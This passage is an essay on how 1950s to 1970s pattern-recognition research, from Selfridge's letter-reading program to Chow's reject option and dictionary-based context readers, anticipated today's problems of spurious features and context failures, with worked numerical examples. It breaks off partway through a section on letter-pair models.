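# What Early Pattern Recognition Research Anticipated About Spurious Features and Context Failures

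## Spurious features, context failures and what counts as anticipating them

Pattern recognition is the branch of computing that sorts inputs such as scanned letters, photographs or written comments into categories. It took shape in the 1950s, when a few engineers began to build machines that learned to read characters from examples. Oliver Selfridge, one of the first of these engineers, described the task in 1955 as "the extraction of the significant features … from a background of irrelevant detail" (quoted by the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, 2020). Machine learning still uses the field's methods and shares two of its problems. A machine may rely on a measurement that goes with the right answer only in its training examples, and the same measurement may indicate different answers in different contexts.

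### Classifiers and how developers test them

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns a label, the name of a category such as "A" or "O", "sheep" or "goat", "toxic" or "acceptable". It chooses the label using features, which are measurements of the input, such as the number of corners in a letter, the colour of the lower half of a photograph or the presence of a certain word. Engineers once chose the features by hand, but modern neural networks derive their own from raw pixels or text. In either case, the decision rule comes from training data, which consists of inputs that already have the correct labels. A training procedure adjusts the rule until its output matches those labels as closely as possible.

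A good match on the training data proves little, because a program could memorise every example. Developers therefore use a held-out test, scoring the finished rule on examples they set aside. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice of splitting the available data at random, so that both parts come from the same source. Such a test catches overfitting, where a rule fits accidents of individual training examples and fails on new ones. It cannot catch a rule's reliance on a regularity that holds throughout the collection but not outside it. Detecting that would require test data with a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on, which a random split rules out by design.

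### A cue that works only in the collected data

In an invented example, a developer wants to tell sheep from goats in photographs, with equal numbers of each. The developer measures two features, whether the ground is grass or rock and whether the tail hangs or stands up. All the photographs come from one valley, where the sheep keep to the meadows and the goats to the cliffs, so the rule "grass means sheep, rock means goat" is right 95% of the time. The tail is a better guide to the species when it is visible, but it is often blurred or out of sight, so the tail rule is right only 80% of the time, both in the valley and elsewhere. On other farms, both animals stand on both kinds of ground, and the background rule is right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

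| Rule | Held-out test: 1,000 photographs from the valley | In use: 1,000 photographs from other farms |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 950 right | 500 right |
| Tail | 800 right | 800 right |

A developer who relies on the held-out test will choose the background rule, which gets 150 more photographs right on that test but 300 fewer right on the other farms. A larger test of the same kind would make the developer more likely to choose the wrong rule.

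Giving the classifier both features does not help either. Suppose the two cues make mistakes independently of each other, and each is wrong equally often for both animals. In the valley the cues disagree on 23% of photographs. The background is right in 19% (0.95 × 0.20) and the tail in the remaining 4% (0.05 × 0.80). The most accurate rule for the valley therefore follows the background whenever the cues disagree, so it gives the same answers as the background alone. On the other farms the cues disagree on half of the photographs, and the tail is right in four out of five of those, but the developer could not have learned this from the valley's photographs.

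The background is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label in the data at hand but not where the classifier will be used. The rule built on it is a shortcut, a learned decision rule that relies on spurious features and still scores well on the usual test. Both definitions depend on where the classifier will be used, since grass is an excellent cue if that is only in the valley. If a fraction q of the photographs in use resemble the valley's and the rest resemble the other farms', the background rule scores 0.95q + 0.50(1 − q), which beats the tail rule's 0.80 whenever q is above two thirds.

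Not everyone uses "spurious" this way. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of bright nights and tides. The phase of the moon drives both, so the correlation is spurious in this sense, but a forecaster could still use it to predict tides quite well. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed, only 12 took a causal view. Researchers faulted a correlation in 126 papers because it failed to carry over to new data, in 104 because it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 because it did harm, and in 53 because a human would not have used it. Some papers gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang also object that researchers who ask for rules that carry over rarely say which settings they should carry over to. This objection is fair, and it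 applies equally to old papers.

Real networks do behave like the invented developer. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small one on pictures in which stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It sorted new pictures with the same layout easily. On pictures that broke the layout it fell to guessing, since it had learned position instead of shape. A rule based on shape, one based on position and one that counted white pixels would all have passed the held-out test. (A convolutional network, a type that applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this particular shortcut, so the design of the machine matters as well as the data.)

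Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a case closer to the sheep and goats. They placed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water and land, mostly in the matching combination. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network labelled 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had labelled every training image correctly, including those 56. Presumably it had memorised them and learned little from them. The small machines of the 1950s had much less capacity to memorise exceptions.

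A model may or may not rely on a cue that predicts the label in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, distinguishes the attributes whose presence changes the probability of a label in the training data from the subset on which the trained model relies. Somebody who notices that nearly all the goats stand on rock has found an attribute that predicts the label. To show that the classifier uses the rock, she has to change the background, leave the goat alone and see whether the predicted label changes.

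### A cue whose meaning depends on its surroundings

Grass has no bearing on whether an animal is a sheep, but many cues are harder to dismiss. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare the name of a director with the word "not". Removing "Spielberg" from a sentence that calls his new film brilliant leaves the sentence just as favourable, whereas removing "not" from a sentence may reverse its verdict. A classifier that marks every review containing "not" as negative will be wrong about "not bad at all", and one that ignores the word will be wrong about "not good". Such mistakes are context failures, in which a feature's meaning depends on its surroundings and the system ignores or misreads them.

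Joshi and colleagues measure the difference with two quantities. The probability of necessity is how often replacing the feature would change the label, in examples that have both. The probability of sufficiency is how often adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither. A director's name scores low on both. A negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because it is needed to determine the label but is not enough by itself. Joshi and colleagues call both features spurious because they define spuriousness as one minus sufficiency, and they admit that on a strict reading this makes almost every word spurious. This broad usage hides the practical difference between the two features, and "context failure" is a better name for the problem with "not".

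They also built a simple version of each case using strings of ten symbols. In the first task, the label is 1 if the first two symbols match, and the symbol 2 doesn't affect the label but tends to appear with one of the labels. In the second, the label is 1 if either the first two symbols match or the string contains a 2, but not both, so a 2 reverses what a match means. The first task could still be solved if every 2 were deleted, but the second could not.

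The same thing happens with real sentences. Joshi and colleagues took a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and removed single features from its internal representation. Removing a planted "!!" had little effect on accuracy. Removing the degree of word overlap between the two sentences, which is a misleading cue by itself but part of the evidence, greatly reduced accuracy on examples that go against the usual pattern. Balancing the training data so that the feature no longer predicted the label also worked better for the "!!" than for overlap. Models did about equally well with and without the "!!", but models trained on pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap. So a developer can crop the sheep and goat photographs or collect more of goats on grass, but to handle "not" she needs a system that learns the combinations, including the rare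 ones.

Measurement gets harder as well. To test whether a model depends on a director's name, one can swap in another name and check that the output stays the same. Removing "not" should change the answer, so the tester has to keep the word and vary everything around it, which introduces new difficulties. On pairs with high overlap where the second sentence does not follow from the first, the same model scored 56.2% on one test set and 93.6% on another. The harder set required understanding grammar that was rare in the training data, such as the passive, so the low score may be due as much to unfamiliar grammar as to overlap.

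The same word can be a spurious feature and also cause context failures. The crowdworkers who wrote contradictory sentences for these data sets often did so by adding a negation. Negation does affect meaning, but this habit made it a better predictor of contradiction in the data sets than it is in ordinary English. Identity terms such as "gay" later caused similar problems in comment filters, because they were over-represented in abusive training comments and whether they are abusive depends on the sentence.

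The word "context" can be confusing here, because people who work on images often use it for the background. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which collects 124 spurious correlations that mislead vision-language models, has a category called "contextual cues". Its example is a person whom a model describes as wet because there is a lake nearby. In this report's vocabulary, the lake is a spurious feature, and the error is not a context failure because "wet" means the same thing near a lake as elsewhere.

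### Contextual significance and contextual robustness

Mendon-Plasek uses two terms for what the early researchers sought. Contextual significance means that the same data may have different effects in different contexts. His present-day example is Perspective, Google's comment-scoring system, because the same words might drive a reader away from one forum but have no effect on a reader of another. Contextual robustness means that decisions or categories developed from past data remain correct for unseen data.

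These are properties a system should have, and the two failures are ways of lacking them. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) gives the example of a handwritten ring that a program should read as the letter O in one place and the number 0 in another. A program that cannot do so has missed the ring's contextual significance. The background rule from the valley lacks contextual robustness. However, a classifier can also lack contextual robustness without having taken a shortcut, as when a worn printing ribbon or a new slang word defeats it. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out in *Beyond generalization* that the meaning of "robustness" in machine learning varies with the community, and that some researchers use it for resistance to deliberate attack.

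The two aims can conflict. A reading machine needs the neighbouring characters to tell O from 0, and a filter needs the surrounding conversation to judge a remark. But any context added this way can also include spurious features, such as the grass around a sheep.

### What counts as anticipation

Saying that somebody in 1960 "anticipated" a problem of 2020 means little without knowing what the person did. I distinguish cases by whether the source named the specific failure rather than warning generally that machines make mistakes, whether it explained the mechanism, and whether it tested a remedy and reported the result. An engineer who wrote that her machine had done badly on photographs from a second farm would have named a failure. She would have explained it if she had added that the type of ground was correlated with the animal in the training photographs, and tested a remedy if she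 had retrained the machine on mixed backgrounds and scored it on a third farm. A source can do one of these things without the others. Many engineers have tried normalisation, the removal of variation such as size or overall brightness before classifying, because it raised the score, without explaining why the score had been low. Test results are also limited to the cases tested, so a remedy that worked on two letters of the alphabet may not work on the others.

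Anticipation in this sense is not evidence of influence. Two papers fifty years apart may describe the same mistake even if nobody who wrote the second had heard of the first. Hull (1979), writing on the history of science, insisted that actual rather than "logical" connections between ideas are what count in their development.

The larger danger is hindsight. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), Quentin Skinner denies that there are perennial problems and argues that we cannot describe what a person did in terms he could not have understood as a description of it. Read strictly, that would forbid calling anything from 1960 a "shortcut" in the modern sense. Chang (2020), in *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, is less strict. He defends a plaque in Leeds that calls Joseph Priestley the discoverer of oxygen. Priestley would have protested that he had discovered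 "dephlogisticated air", but Chang thinks the plaque is useful because it corrects the habit of giving Lavoisier all the credit. He argues that historians cannot step out of the present, and that the categories of the people they study are not always the best ones for explaining what those people did.

Chang has the stronger argument here, provided that the old words come first and the modern term is openly presented as a translation. The translation can be wrong even when the facts match. Early researchers distrusted percentage-correct scores, which sounds like a modern complaint about held-out tests. But according to Mendon-Plasek, they distrusted them because data and methods varied too much between projects for such scores to be used to compare machines, and many of them valued a learning program's capacity for originality. They also knew that the letter A could look different, even contradictorily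 so, in two sets of labelled images. A reader today would call that biased data, but Selfridge considered a machine's sensitivity to its particular examples a strength, because people also learn from experience what is significant.

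## Selfridge and the problem of significance, 1955 to 1960

In March 1955 Oliver Selfridge spoke in a session on "learning machines" at a computer conference in Los Angeles. He worked at Lincoln Laboratory, a military-funded research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Husbands, in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, Selfridge was born in London in 1926 and studied mathematics at MIT under Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In his three-page paper in the Institute of Radio Engineers' *Proceedings of the 1955 Western Joint Computer Conference* (1955), he defines pattern recognition three times, each time as the extraction of significant features from "a background of irrelevant detail".

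Selfridge understood pattern recognition broadly. One of his examples is a row of vertical spikes, which a recogniser reduces from perhaps 100 bits of data to a single bit indicating whether most of the spikes are at the left end or the right. Another is chess. Every arrangement of the pieces either allows White to force a win or does not, so a player who could sort positions into those two classes would never need any other skill.

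Selfridge thought "significant" was probably the most important word in the definition. He said that significance depends first on context and second on experience. To illustrate context, he printed the words THE and CAT with the same ambiguous shape, between an H and an A, as the middle letter of each. Readers easily see an H in the first word and an A in the second. A machine that read the shape as the same letter in both words would misread one of them, which is a context failure, and Selfridge's figure is still one of the clearest examples of the problem. But he added only that context is itself a product of experience, and that experience also affects what people regard as significant.

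The program Selfridge went on to describe could not have read his figure, because it examined one letter at a time. Two identical drawings would always have produced the same measurements and the same answer. Only later did engineers build reading machines that used the neighbouring letters.

### From a picture to a number

The program was meant to recognise block capitals however somebody drew them. Selfridge listed differences that should not affect the answer, including the letter's size, position, line thickness and, within limits, tilt, as well as the angle between the two uprights of an A. Storing a template for every combination would have taken an "embarrassingly large number" of templates. He proposed instead to put each picture through a sequence of simple operations that ended in a single number.

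His colleague Gerald Dinneen spoke next and explained the operations. The picture was a grid of 90 by 90 cells, each black or white. The first operation, averaging, counts the black cells in the 5-by-5 square around each cell and makes the new cell black if the count reaches a chosen threshold, and white otherwise. With a threshold of 5, an isolated speck of four black cells disappears because no square around it contains five, and small holes in a stroke fill up. Higher thresholds thin the strokes. On one of Dinneen's A's, a threshold of 15 isolated the corner and the two junctions with the crossbar.

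Dinneen also tried setting each cell's threshold by the amount of black in a wider 15-by-15 square, so that dense regions had a higher threshold. He compared this to automatic gain control, the circuit that evens out a radio's volume. It was an early form of normalisation, applied to each neighbourhood separately. He had no photographs of it and reported only that the results looked favourable.

The second operation, edging, removes black cells that have similar surroundings on both sides. For each black cell, the program checks whether each of the other black cells in the 7-by-7 square around it has a counterpart on the opposite side, at the same distance from the centre. It checks three neighbouring positions on the opposite side, so that a slight curve still counts as balanced. A cell without a counterpart scores two points if it is in one of the two inner rings and one point if in the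 outer ring. The central cell stays black only if the total exceeds a chosen fraction of the number of black cells around it.

In a horizontal line one cell thick, a cell in the middle has three black cells on each side, all with counterparts, so its score is 0 and it turns white. A cell at the end has three black cells on one side and none on the other, so its score is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The threshold can be at most 3, so the end cell always stays black. Edging therefore tends to erase lines and keep their ends, corners and junctions.

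Finally, a "blob counter" would count the separate black regions that remained. A thin A has five points of interest: the top, the two feet and the two ends of the crossbar. Edging reduced one of Dinneen's A's to five blobs. Selfridge's example was a square, which leaves four blobs after one round of averaging and two of edging. He pointed out that many things have four corners but no triangle does, so the count can distinguish squares from triangles.

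Selfridge also said plainly that no sequence of the program's two operations could tell a U from a C. Both operations treat all directions alike, and a U may be just a C turned through 90 degrees. The same property made the program tolerant of tilt, but Selfridge wanted it to tolerate only a limited amount, and these operations tolerate any amount. He hoped to add measurements of curvature and of the relative positions of the blobs.

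Most of this was still a plan in 1955. Dinneen, helped by the programmers B. Jensen and M. Kannel, had run averaging and edging on letters and simple shapes, mostly A's and O's. The blob counter was only a proposal, and his next task was to try a promising sequence on many A's and plot the counts. The program had not yet identified any letters, so neither he nor Selfridge reported how often it was correct. The computer took about 20 seconds to average a letter and two minutes to edge one, so Selfridge's sequence for squares would have taken more than four minutes a picture, or about seven hours for a hundred pictures.

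### Letting the computer choose the sequences

Selfridge wanted the computer to find the useful sequences itself, rather than have a person pick them. It would begin with a few short ones chosen at random, because it should have no prior knowledge of what it would see. It would then receive A's and O's with their labels. For every sequence it would store two distributions, one for each letter, recording how often each blob count occurred. To identify a new letter, it would run several sequences and compare the counts with the stored distributions.

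The computer would discard sequences with flat distributions, where every count was about equally common, because these carry no information about the letter. It would keep sequences whose counts differed consistently between the letters. It would then construct new sequences that resembled the successful ones, based on how often one operation followed another.

Suppose that three sequences have survived: average-edge-edge, average-edge-edge-edge and average-average-edge. In these, another operation follows averaging four times, and three of those times it is edging. The computer would therefore choose edging after averaging with a probability of three quarters, and would always follow edging with more edging. Selfridge claimed only that this method should do better than ignoring what had already worked. He considered this use of past success the crucial point of learning.

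### A stain on the A sheets

The selection rule has a weakness that neither Selfridge nor Dinneen discussed. The example below is hypothetical, and Selfridge reported no such failure. Suppose all the training A's are on sheets of paper with a small stain in one corner, well clear of the letter, and all the O's are on clean sheets. (Dinneen's actual pictures reached the computer as numbers on a tape.) A solid stain, three cells by three, survives averaging at T = 5 and grows slightly.

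On clean paper, the sequence that averages once and then counts the blobs cannot distinguish a cleanly drawn A from an O, because each is a single connected region and gives a count of 1. On the training sheets, it separates the letters perfectly, giving 2 for every A and 1 for every O, so the rule keeps it. A sequence that finds the corners of the A might do worse, because its count would vary with the drawing. New sequences would then tend to resemble the one that detects the stain. When the machine later received an A on clean paper, the blob-counting sequence would give 1, which would count as evidence for an O.

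By "irrelevant detail," Selfridge meant things that vary from one A to the next, such as size and thickness. His rule can handle these because a measurement that only tracks a letter's size has the same distribution for A's and O's. The stain is also irrelevant to the letter, but it does not vary among the training A's, and the rule can use only the labels to separate relevant measurements from irrelevant ones. Selfridge therefore identified irrelevant detail as the central difficulty of the field, but not the kind that correlates with the label and produces a spurious feature.

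Dinneen defined a pattern as the class of all pictures that cause the same output in the machine, which makes the problem harder to see. By that definition the machine cannot misclassify a picture, and "a sheet with two blobs" is as valid a pattern as any other. However, he also wrote that the machine should put each picture in its proper class and that, for the time being, the designer decides what belongs there, so the stain counts as a mistake only by the designer's standard.

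The design did limit the damage. Dinneen had deliberately avoided operations that might work very well for A's and O's but badly for other shapes. Walter Pitts, a mathematician who worked on the nervous system and commented on the session, explained that the two speakers had chosen both operations because they imitated known properties of animal vision. A program that can only average, edge and count black cells cannot exploit, say, a difference in the tint of the paper. Later researchers studied shortcut learning in deep networks, which can use far more cues.

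The Institute of Radio Engineers volume also contains an experiment that shows one way to find out what a machine has learned. Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley, also of Lincoln Laboratory, trained small networks to distinguish the input 11110000 from 00001111. Many rules can do this, including one that reads only the first digit. Clark and Farley then switched off the learning and presented all 256 possible eight-digit inputs. The networks mostly classified an input by which half contained more ones, but with many exceptions. On 31 of the inputs, three networks gave three different answers. A majority vote among the three improved the results on the other inputs.

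Nobody could repeat this for letters, since a grid of 8,100 cells allows 2^8100 pictures. But a tester who suspected that the stain mattered would need only a few pictures, made by adding a stain to an O or removing one from an A.

### Who decides what is significant

Selfridge came closer to the problem of the stain in other remarks from 1955, which Mendon-Plasek quotes. A dog can learn to respond to a bell, but first it has to identify the bell as the stimulus, and the ringing never sends the same set of nerve impulses to its brain twice. Selfridge asked how the dog comes to treat all ringings as the same thing. He proposed a program that tries out new patterns as guesses, guided by a quantity to maximise, which he called "hedony".

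This is again a question about variation among examples that belong together. The stain raises a different question. If the keeper's footsteps always precede the bell, why should the dog respond to the bell and not to the footsteps? Both predict dinner equally well, so maximising a reward would not favour either one while they always occur together. To tell them apart, the dog would need to hear the bell without the footsteps.

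Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, chaired the 1955 session and was more cautious about learning programs than Selfridge. He wrote in his introduction that a machine can "think" only to the extent that its users and designers have examined all the situations that might arise and given it an unambiguous criterion for each. According to Mendon-Plasek, Selfridge thought that a program that identified what was significant might make good decisions even if its programmer understood those decisions poorly, and might develop actions that nobody had anticipated.

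The stain supports Ware, since it is the sort of situation that a designer fails to examine. But his condition is impossible to meet for handwriting, and people wanted machines that learn from examples because they could not list every case in advance. His remark is also very general. He warns that a program will be no better than the thought behind it, but he does not explain how a program could score well for the wrong reason.

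In 1958, at a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Selfridge presented a larger design called Pandemonium, after the capital of Hell in Milton's *Paradise Lost*. *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) proposed many nearly independent modules working in parallel, partly because such an assembly is easier to modify than a machine in which every part immediately affects every other. Selfridge thought the design less rigid than many earlier proposals, but he did not suggest that it could learn to type merely from hearing speech. According to Mendon-Plasek, few people imitated it at the time, despite its prominence in some histories.

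A learning machine still needs a standard for what counts as a correct answer. In Selfridge's 1955 approach, as Mendon-Plasek reads it, nobody has an ideal letter A to consult, but a machine can always learn a class of pictures that serves the purpose. The standard then has to come from the people who write and read the letter, and they do not regard a stain as part of it. The machine can learn their judgement only from labelled examples. If every A in those examples is on a stained sheet, the labels are as consistent with the stain as with the readers' judgement.

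The British physicist Donald MacKay, who had been thinking along these lines since the early 1950s, made the user part of the definition. He argued that a machine that recognises triangles by comparing them with a template may do badly on cases nobody foresaw. He suggested that it should work more like a blindfolded person who runs a finger around the outline and recognises a triangle by the sequence of movements. Such a machine would describe the world in terms of its own actions, and two machines with the same training data might form different descriptions, as Mendon-Plasek explains.

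By 1969 MacKay had turned this into a principle, which Mendon-Plasek calls the pattern-for-an-agent. MacKay wrote that the problem of recognising a pattern is ill-defined until someone specifies what kind of agent will use it and what that agent can do. He insisted that this made patterns relative but not subjective. In the case of the stained sheets, the letter is significant and the stain irrelevant to a clerk who wants the text. To an archivist who wants to know which office the sheets came from, the stain may be the significant feature and the letter part of the background. Each can be right or wrong about a given sheet, and a machine built for one would be useless to the other.

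### Narrow use as a safeguard

If a pattern belongs to a particular user with a particular purpose, a machine that does one job in one place is not inferior to a general one. Mendon-Plasek argues that researchers of the period considered such narrowness a virtue. They could not list all the inputs a machine would receive or derive its correctness from first principles, so they trusted a machine because it performed a specific task consistently, not because of the size of its data set or the speed of the computer. Customers seem to have wanted narrow machines too. In 1968 the engineer Jacob Rabinow said that nobody had ever asked his company for a reading machine that could program itself, "not even semi-seriously". Most businesses needed a machine for one prescribed typeface, and he thought five to ten typefaces were more than enough for most others.

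Narrow use reduces the danger from spurious features. A machine that only reads sheets from the office that supplied its training examples can rely on a stain without doing harm, as long as the office keeps staining its A's. Someone is also more likely to notice errors, because the same few people see the output every day and know what it should be.

But this protection depends on conditions that the machine does not check. If the office changes its paper supplier, the distribution shifts even though the machine's location and task stay the same. Another office may also borrow the machine because it works well. Mendon-Plasek sees this second danger in present-day systems, where people take a pattern made for one agent and reuse it elsewhere. He notes that the resulting conclusions can be fictitious, and unjust when they affect historically marginalised groups.

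He also writes that contemporary readers may find the work of Selfridge and his colleagues "woefully unconcerned" about the peculiarities of the labelled data. He accepts that the concern is justified but thinks it obscures what the researchers were trying to do. They did not believe in an absolute definition of the letter A, so they had no special collection of A's they could use to correct their own, and any set of examples was provisional. They cared about which differences between the examples affected the task, and whether the machine kept working on new ones.

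This convincingly explains why they did not look for stains, but it is less convincing as a defence. MacKay's principle dates from 1969 and cannot show what Selfridge had in mind fourteen years earlier. The 1955 program also lacked the safeguard of a narrow use, because it had no users. Dinneen said that he and Selfridge were studying how a reading machine might work and were not trying to build an efficient one. MacKay's principle, if applied, also counts against relying on the stain. If the agent is a clerk who wants to read letters from any sheet that arrives, a machine that relies on the stain is wrong by the clerk's own standard. Testing the machine on a few A's on clean paper would have been enough to show whether it relied on the stain.

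## Character readers that rejected doubtful letters or consulted their neighbours, 1957 to 1978

Selfridge's program had to choose a letter for every picture, even one too smudged for a person to read. Between 1957 and 1978, engineers built reading machines that could reject a doubtful character or use the rest of the word to identify it. Rejecting doubtful characters reduced errors but left more work for clerks. Consulting neighbouring letters could reduce errors without adding work, but some of the errors that remained were harder to notice.

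### Weighing errors against rejections

C. K. Chow worked for the Burroughs Corporation, a maker of business machines. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated character recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald had developed for choosing between actions with uncertain results. The designer assigns a penalty to every possible outcome, and the machine makes the decision with the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call this table of penalties a loss function.

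Some errors can be more serious than others. In a passage that Mendon-Plasek quotes, Chow remarks that registering a four as an asterisk may be less serious than registering it as a nine. This is probably because a clerk will notice an asterisk in a sum of money, while a nine looks as plausible there as a four.

In the simplest case, a correct answer costs nothing, any wrong answer costs e, and a rejection costs r, which is less than e. Let p be the probability of the most likely label, given what the machine has measured. If the machine announces that label, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is e(1 − p). If it rejects the character, the cost is r. Announcing the label is therefore cheaper when

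e(1 − p) < r, which is the same as p > 1 − r/e.

Suppose correcting a wrong digit costs a bank 50 cents, and having a clerk handle a rejected digit costs 5 cents. The threshold is then 1 − 5/50 = 0.90. At p = 0.95, announcing the label costs 2.5 cents on average, so the machine should announce it. At p = 0.80, announcing costs 10 cents on average, so the machine should reject the digit. If only two labels are possible, p never falls below 0.5, and rejection is worthwhile only if it costs less than half as much as an error.

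Chow offered another criterion, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. This suits a user who knows how many rejected characters the clerks can handle but not what a mistake costs. The same kind of threshold satisfies both criteria. *Pattern Recognition with Linear Functions*, an article from IBM, explains why the trade-off between errors and rejections is unavoidable. If the machine announces a label only for a narrower range of measurements, it makes fewer wrong identifications but rejects more characters.

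Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the error rate can be worked out from the rejections. Suppose that lowering the confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.89 lets through 200 more characters out of 10,000. Each has a 10% to 11% chance of being wrong, so together they add about 21 errors. Adding up the errors from every such step, starting from the strictest threshold, and dividing by the 10,000 characters gives the total error rate without anyone checking the answers.

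This calculation is only as good as the probabilities. Chow considered characters damaged by worn printing or by noise in the reading device. Such damage often leaves a machine uncertain, but a spurious feature may not. In the hypothetical case of the stained sheets, a machine that relied on the blob count alone would classify an A on clean paper as an O with probability 1, and no threshold would reject it. Modern networks with a reject option can fail in the same way.

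Designers also found the probabilities hard to obtain. Mendon-Plasek calls measuring them on actual machines a formidable challenge and says many engineers who built prototypes largely ignored the theory until the early 1970s.

### Letting the whole word decide

A person has to read any character the machine rejects, unless the machine can try again with more information. In *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, Bledsoe and Browning (1959) suggested that when the best and second-best labels scored close together, the machine could start a slower program that would take "a second, and 'more careful look'". The extra information that helped them most was the rest of the word.

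Their basic method used a grid of 10 by 15 photocells, divided at random into small groups. In training, the computer recorded which combinations of light and dark each group had shown for each of 36 characters. To read a new character, it counted, for each of the 36, how many groups showed a combination recorded for that character, and it chose the one with the highest count.

To use context, the program compared the unknown word with every word of the same length in its vocabulary. It added up the scores for each word's letters in their positions and chose the word with the highest total. In one handwritten THE, where each letter could score up to 50, T scored highest in the first position with 49. In the second position, H scored 47 and K scored 48, and in the third, E and U tied at 50. Letter by letter, the machine read TKU. The dictionary totals were 146 for THE (49 + 47 + 50), 144 for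 TIE, 143 for LIE and 120 for ARE, and the program chose THE over 100 other three-letter words.

Trained on 11 sample alphabets, with photocells in groups of five, the program read 50% of handwritten characters correctly. Normalising each character's position raised this to 59%, and adding context raised it to 94%. The vocabulary contained 677 common short words, and Bledsoe and Browning said that a larger one would obviously lower the score.

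In *The Use of Context in Pattern Recognition*, a survey of such methods, Toussaint (1978) attributes the high rate of correction to the dictionary letting only valid words through. The wrong answers are therefore valid words too. Bledsoe and Browning gave their machine the handwritten sentence THE COMPUTATION IS DONE BY THE USUAL MACHINE. With photocells in pairs, the machine read USUAL letter by letter as UUEET, an obvious mistake. The dictionary changed it to GREAT. It also changed IS to IT, which makes the sentence ungrammatical, but a reader would have no reason to suspect "the great machine".

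With groups of five photocells, the same dictionary method recovered the whole sentence. The test favoured the method, since every word in the sentence, including COMPUTATION, must have been in the vocabulary.

### Adding the frequency of the word

Bledsoe and Browning's program treated all the words in its vocabulary as equally likely. Compound decision theory, which chooses the labels of a whole sequence together, shows how to take account of the fact that some words are much commoner than others. Toussaint uses it as the common framework for all the methods in his survey. For a word of N letters, the machine should choose the letters θ₁ to θ_N that maximise

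log P(X₁ | θ₁) + … + log P(X_N | θ_N) + log P(θ₁, …, θ_N),

where X₁ to X_N are the measurements of the successive characters. The terms for the separate letters measure how well the shapes fit the proposed word, and the last term measures how common the word is.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of a word given the shapes is proportional to the probability of the shapes given the word, multiplied by the probability of the word. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Splitting the shapes into separate terms requires assuming that the shape of each letter depends only on which letter it is. Toussaint points out that this is false for joined handwriting, where an O may look different after a D than after another O, but without this assumption the problem would be unmanageable.

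His example is a machine that has read the word TAE, a mistake that Selfridge's ambiguous letter in THE CAT could easily cause. The machine no longer has the original measurements, but it has a table of how often its classifier confuses each letter with every other letter. The numbers here are invented. The classifier gives the right letter 90% of the time, reads H as A 10% of the time, and reads I as A 0.1% of the time. THE makes up 6% of all words, TIE 0.002%, and TAE, which occurs in Korean names, 0.00001%. The logarithms are to base 10.

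| Candidate | Fit of the letters | Frequency of the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| THE | log (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = −1.09 | log 0.06 = −1.22 | −2.31 |
| TAE | log (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = −0.14 | log 0.0000001 = −7.00 | −7.14 |
| TIE | log (0.9 × 0.001 × 0.9) = −3.09 | log 0.00002 = −4.70 | −7.79 |

The letters alone favour TAE over THE by nine to one. Once the frequencies are included, THE is about 67,000 times as probable as TAE. Choosing THE is right in ordinary English, because a TAE in the output is almost always a misread THE.

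### A rare name becomes a common word

The same calculation can turn a correct reading into an error. Suppose the surname COAK is clearly printed and the classifier reads all four letters correctly. Suppose also that it reads A as A 90% of the time and O as A 2% of the time, so that on the letters alone COAK is 45 times as likely as COOK. If COOK is one word in 10,000 and COAK is one in 100 million, COOK is 10,000 times as common, and the calculation gives COOK by 222 to 1. If COAK is missing from the dictionary, its probability is zero however clear the print.

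A proofreader has no reason to question the misreading "Mrs Cook", because Cook is an ordinary name. A machine that didn't use context would have read the name correctly. If it had made a mistake, it might have printed CQAK, which the proofreader could see was wrong.

Chow's reject option does not catch the mistake either. The calculated probability of COOK is 222/223, or about 0.996, well above the threshold of 0.90 in the bank example. That figure is correct for text with these frequencies, since nearly every COAK that the classifier reports would be a misread COOK. But if Mrs Coak's name makes up one word in 200 of a letter about her, and the other numbers stay the same, the formula gives odds of more than 2,000 to 1 in favour of COAK.

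A word's frequency in general English therefore acts like a spurious feature when the machine reads this letter. Engineers introduced it when they added context to prevent errors such as TAE.

At least one designer stated the limitation. *A Program for Correcting Spelling Errors* (Blair, 1960) describes a program that uses a scoring rule to shorten each word to four letters, so that ABSORBENT and the misspelling ABSORBANT both become ABBT and the program can match them. Blair claimed only that it could correct text in which every word belongs to its vocabulary, which excludes a letter about Mrs Coak.

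Another protection is to leave clear characters alone. *Method and apparatus for context-aided recognition*, an IBM patent (Balm, 1977), describes a reader that consults the surrounding characters only when an identification is questionable. To save storage, it replaces each neighbour with one of a few codes, each covering part of the alphabet. With five codes, for example, two neighbours on each side would give 625 combinations instead of the 456,976 that 26 letters allow. Such a machine would keep a clear A in COAK, but it would also fail to correct an H that the classifier had confidently misread as an A.

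### Letter pairs instead of a list of words

In the 1970s, a large dictionary took up a lot of storage, and comparing the machine's reading with every word in it took time. The alternative was to store how often each letter follows any given letter. This treats the language as a Markov chain, in which the probability of a letter depends only on the one before it (or the two before it, if the machine stores triples).

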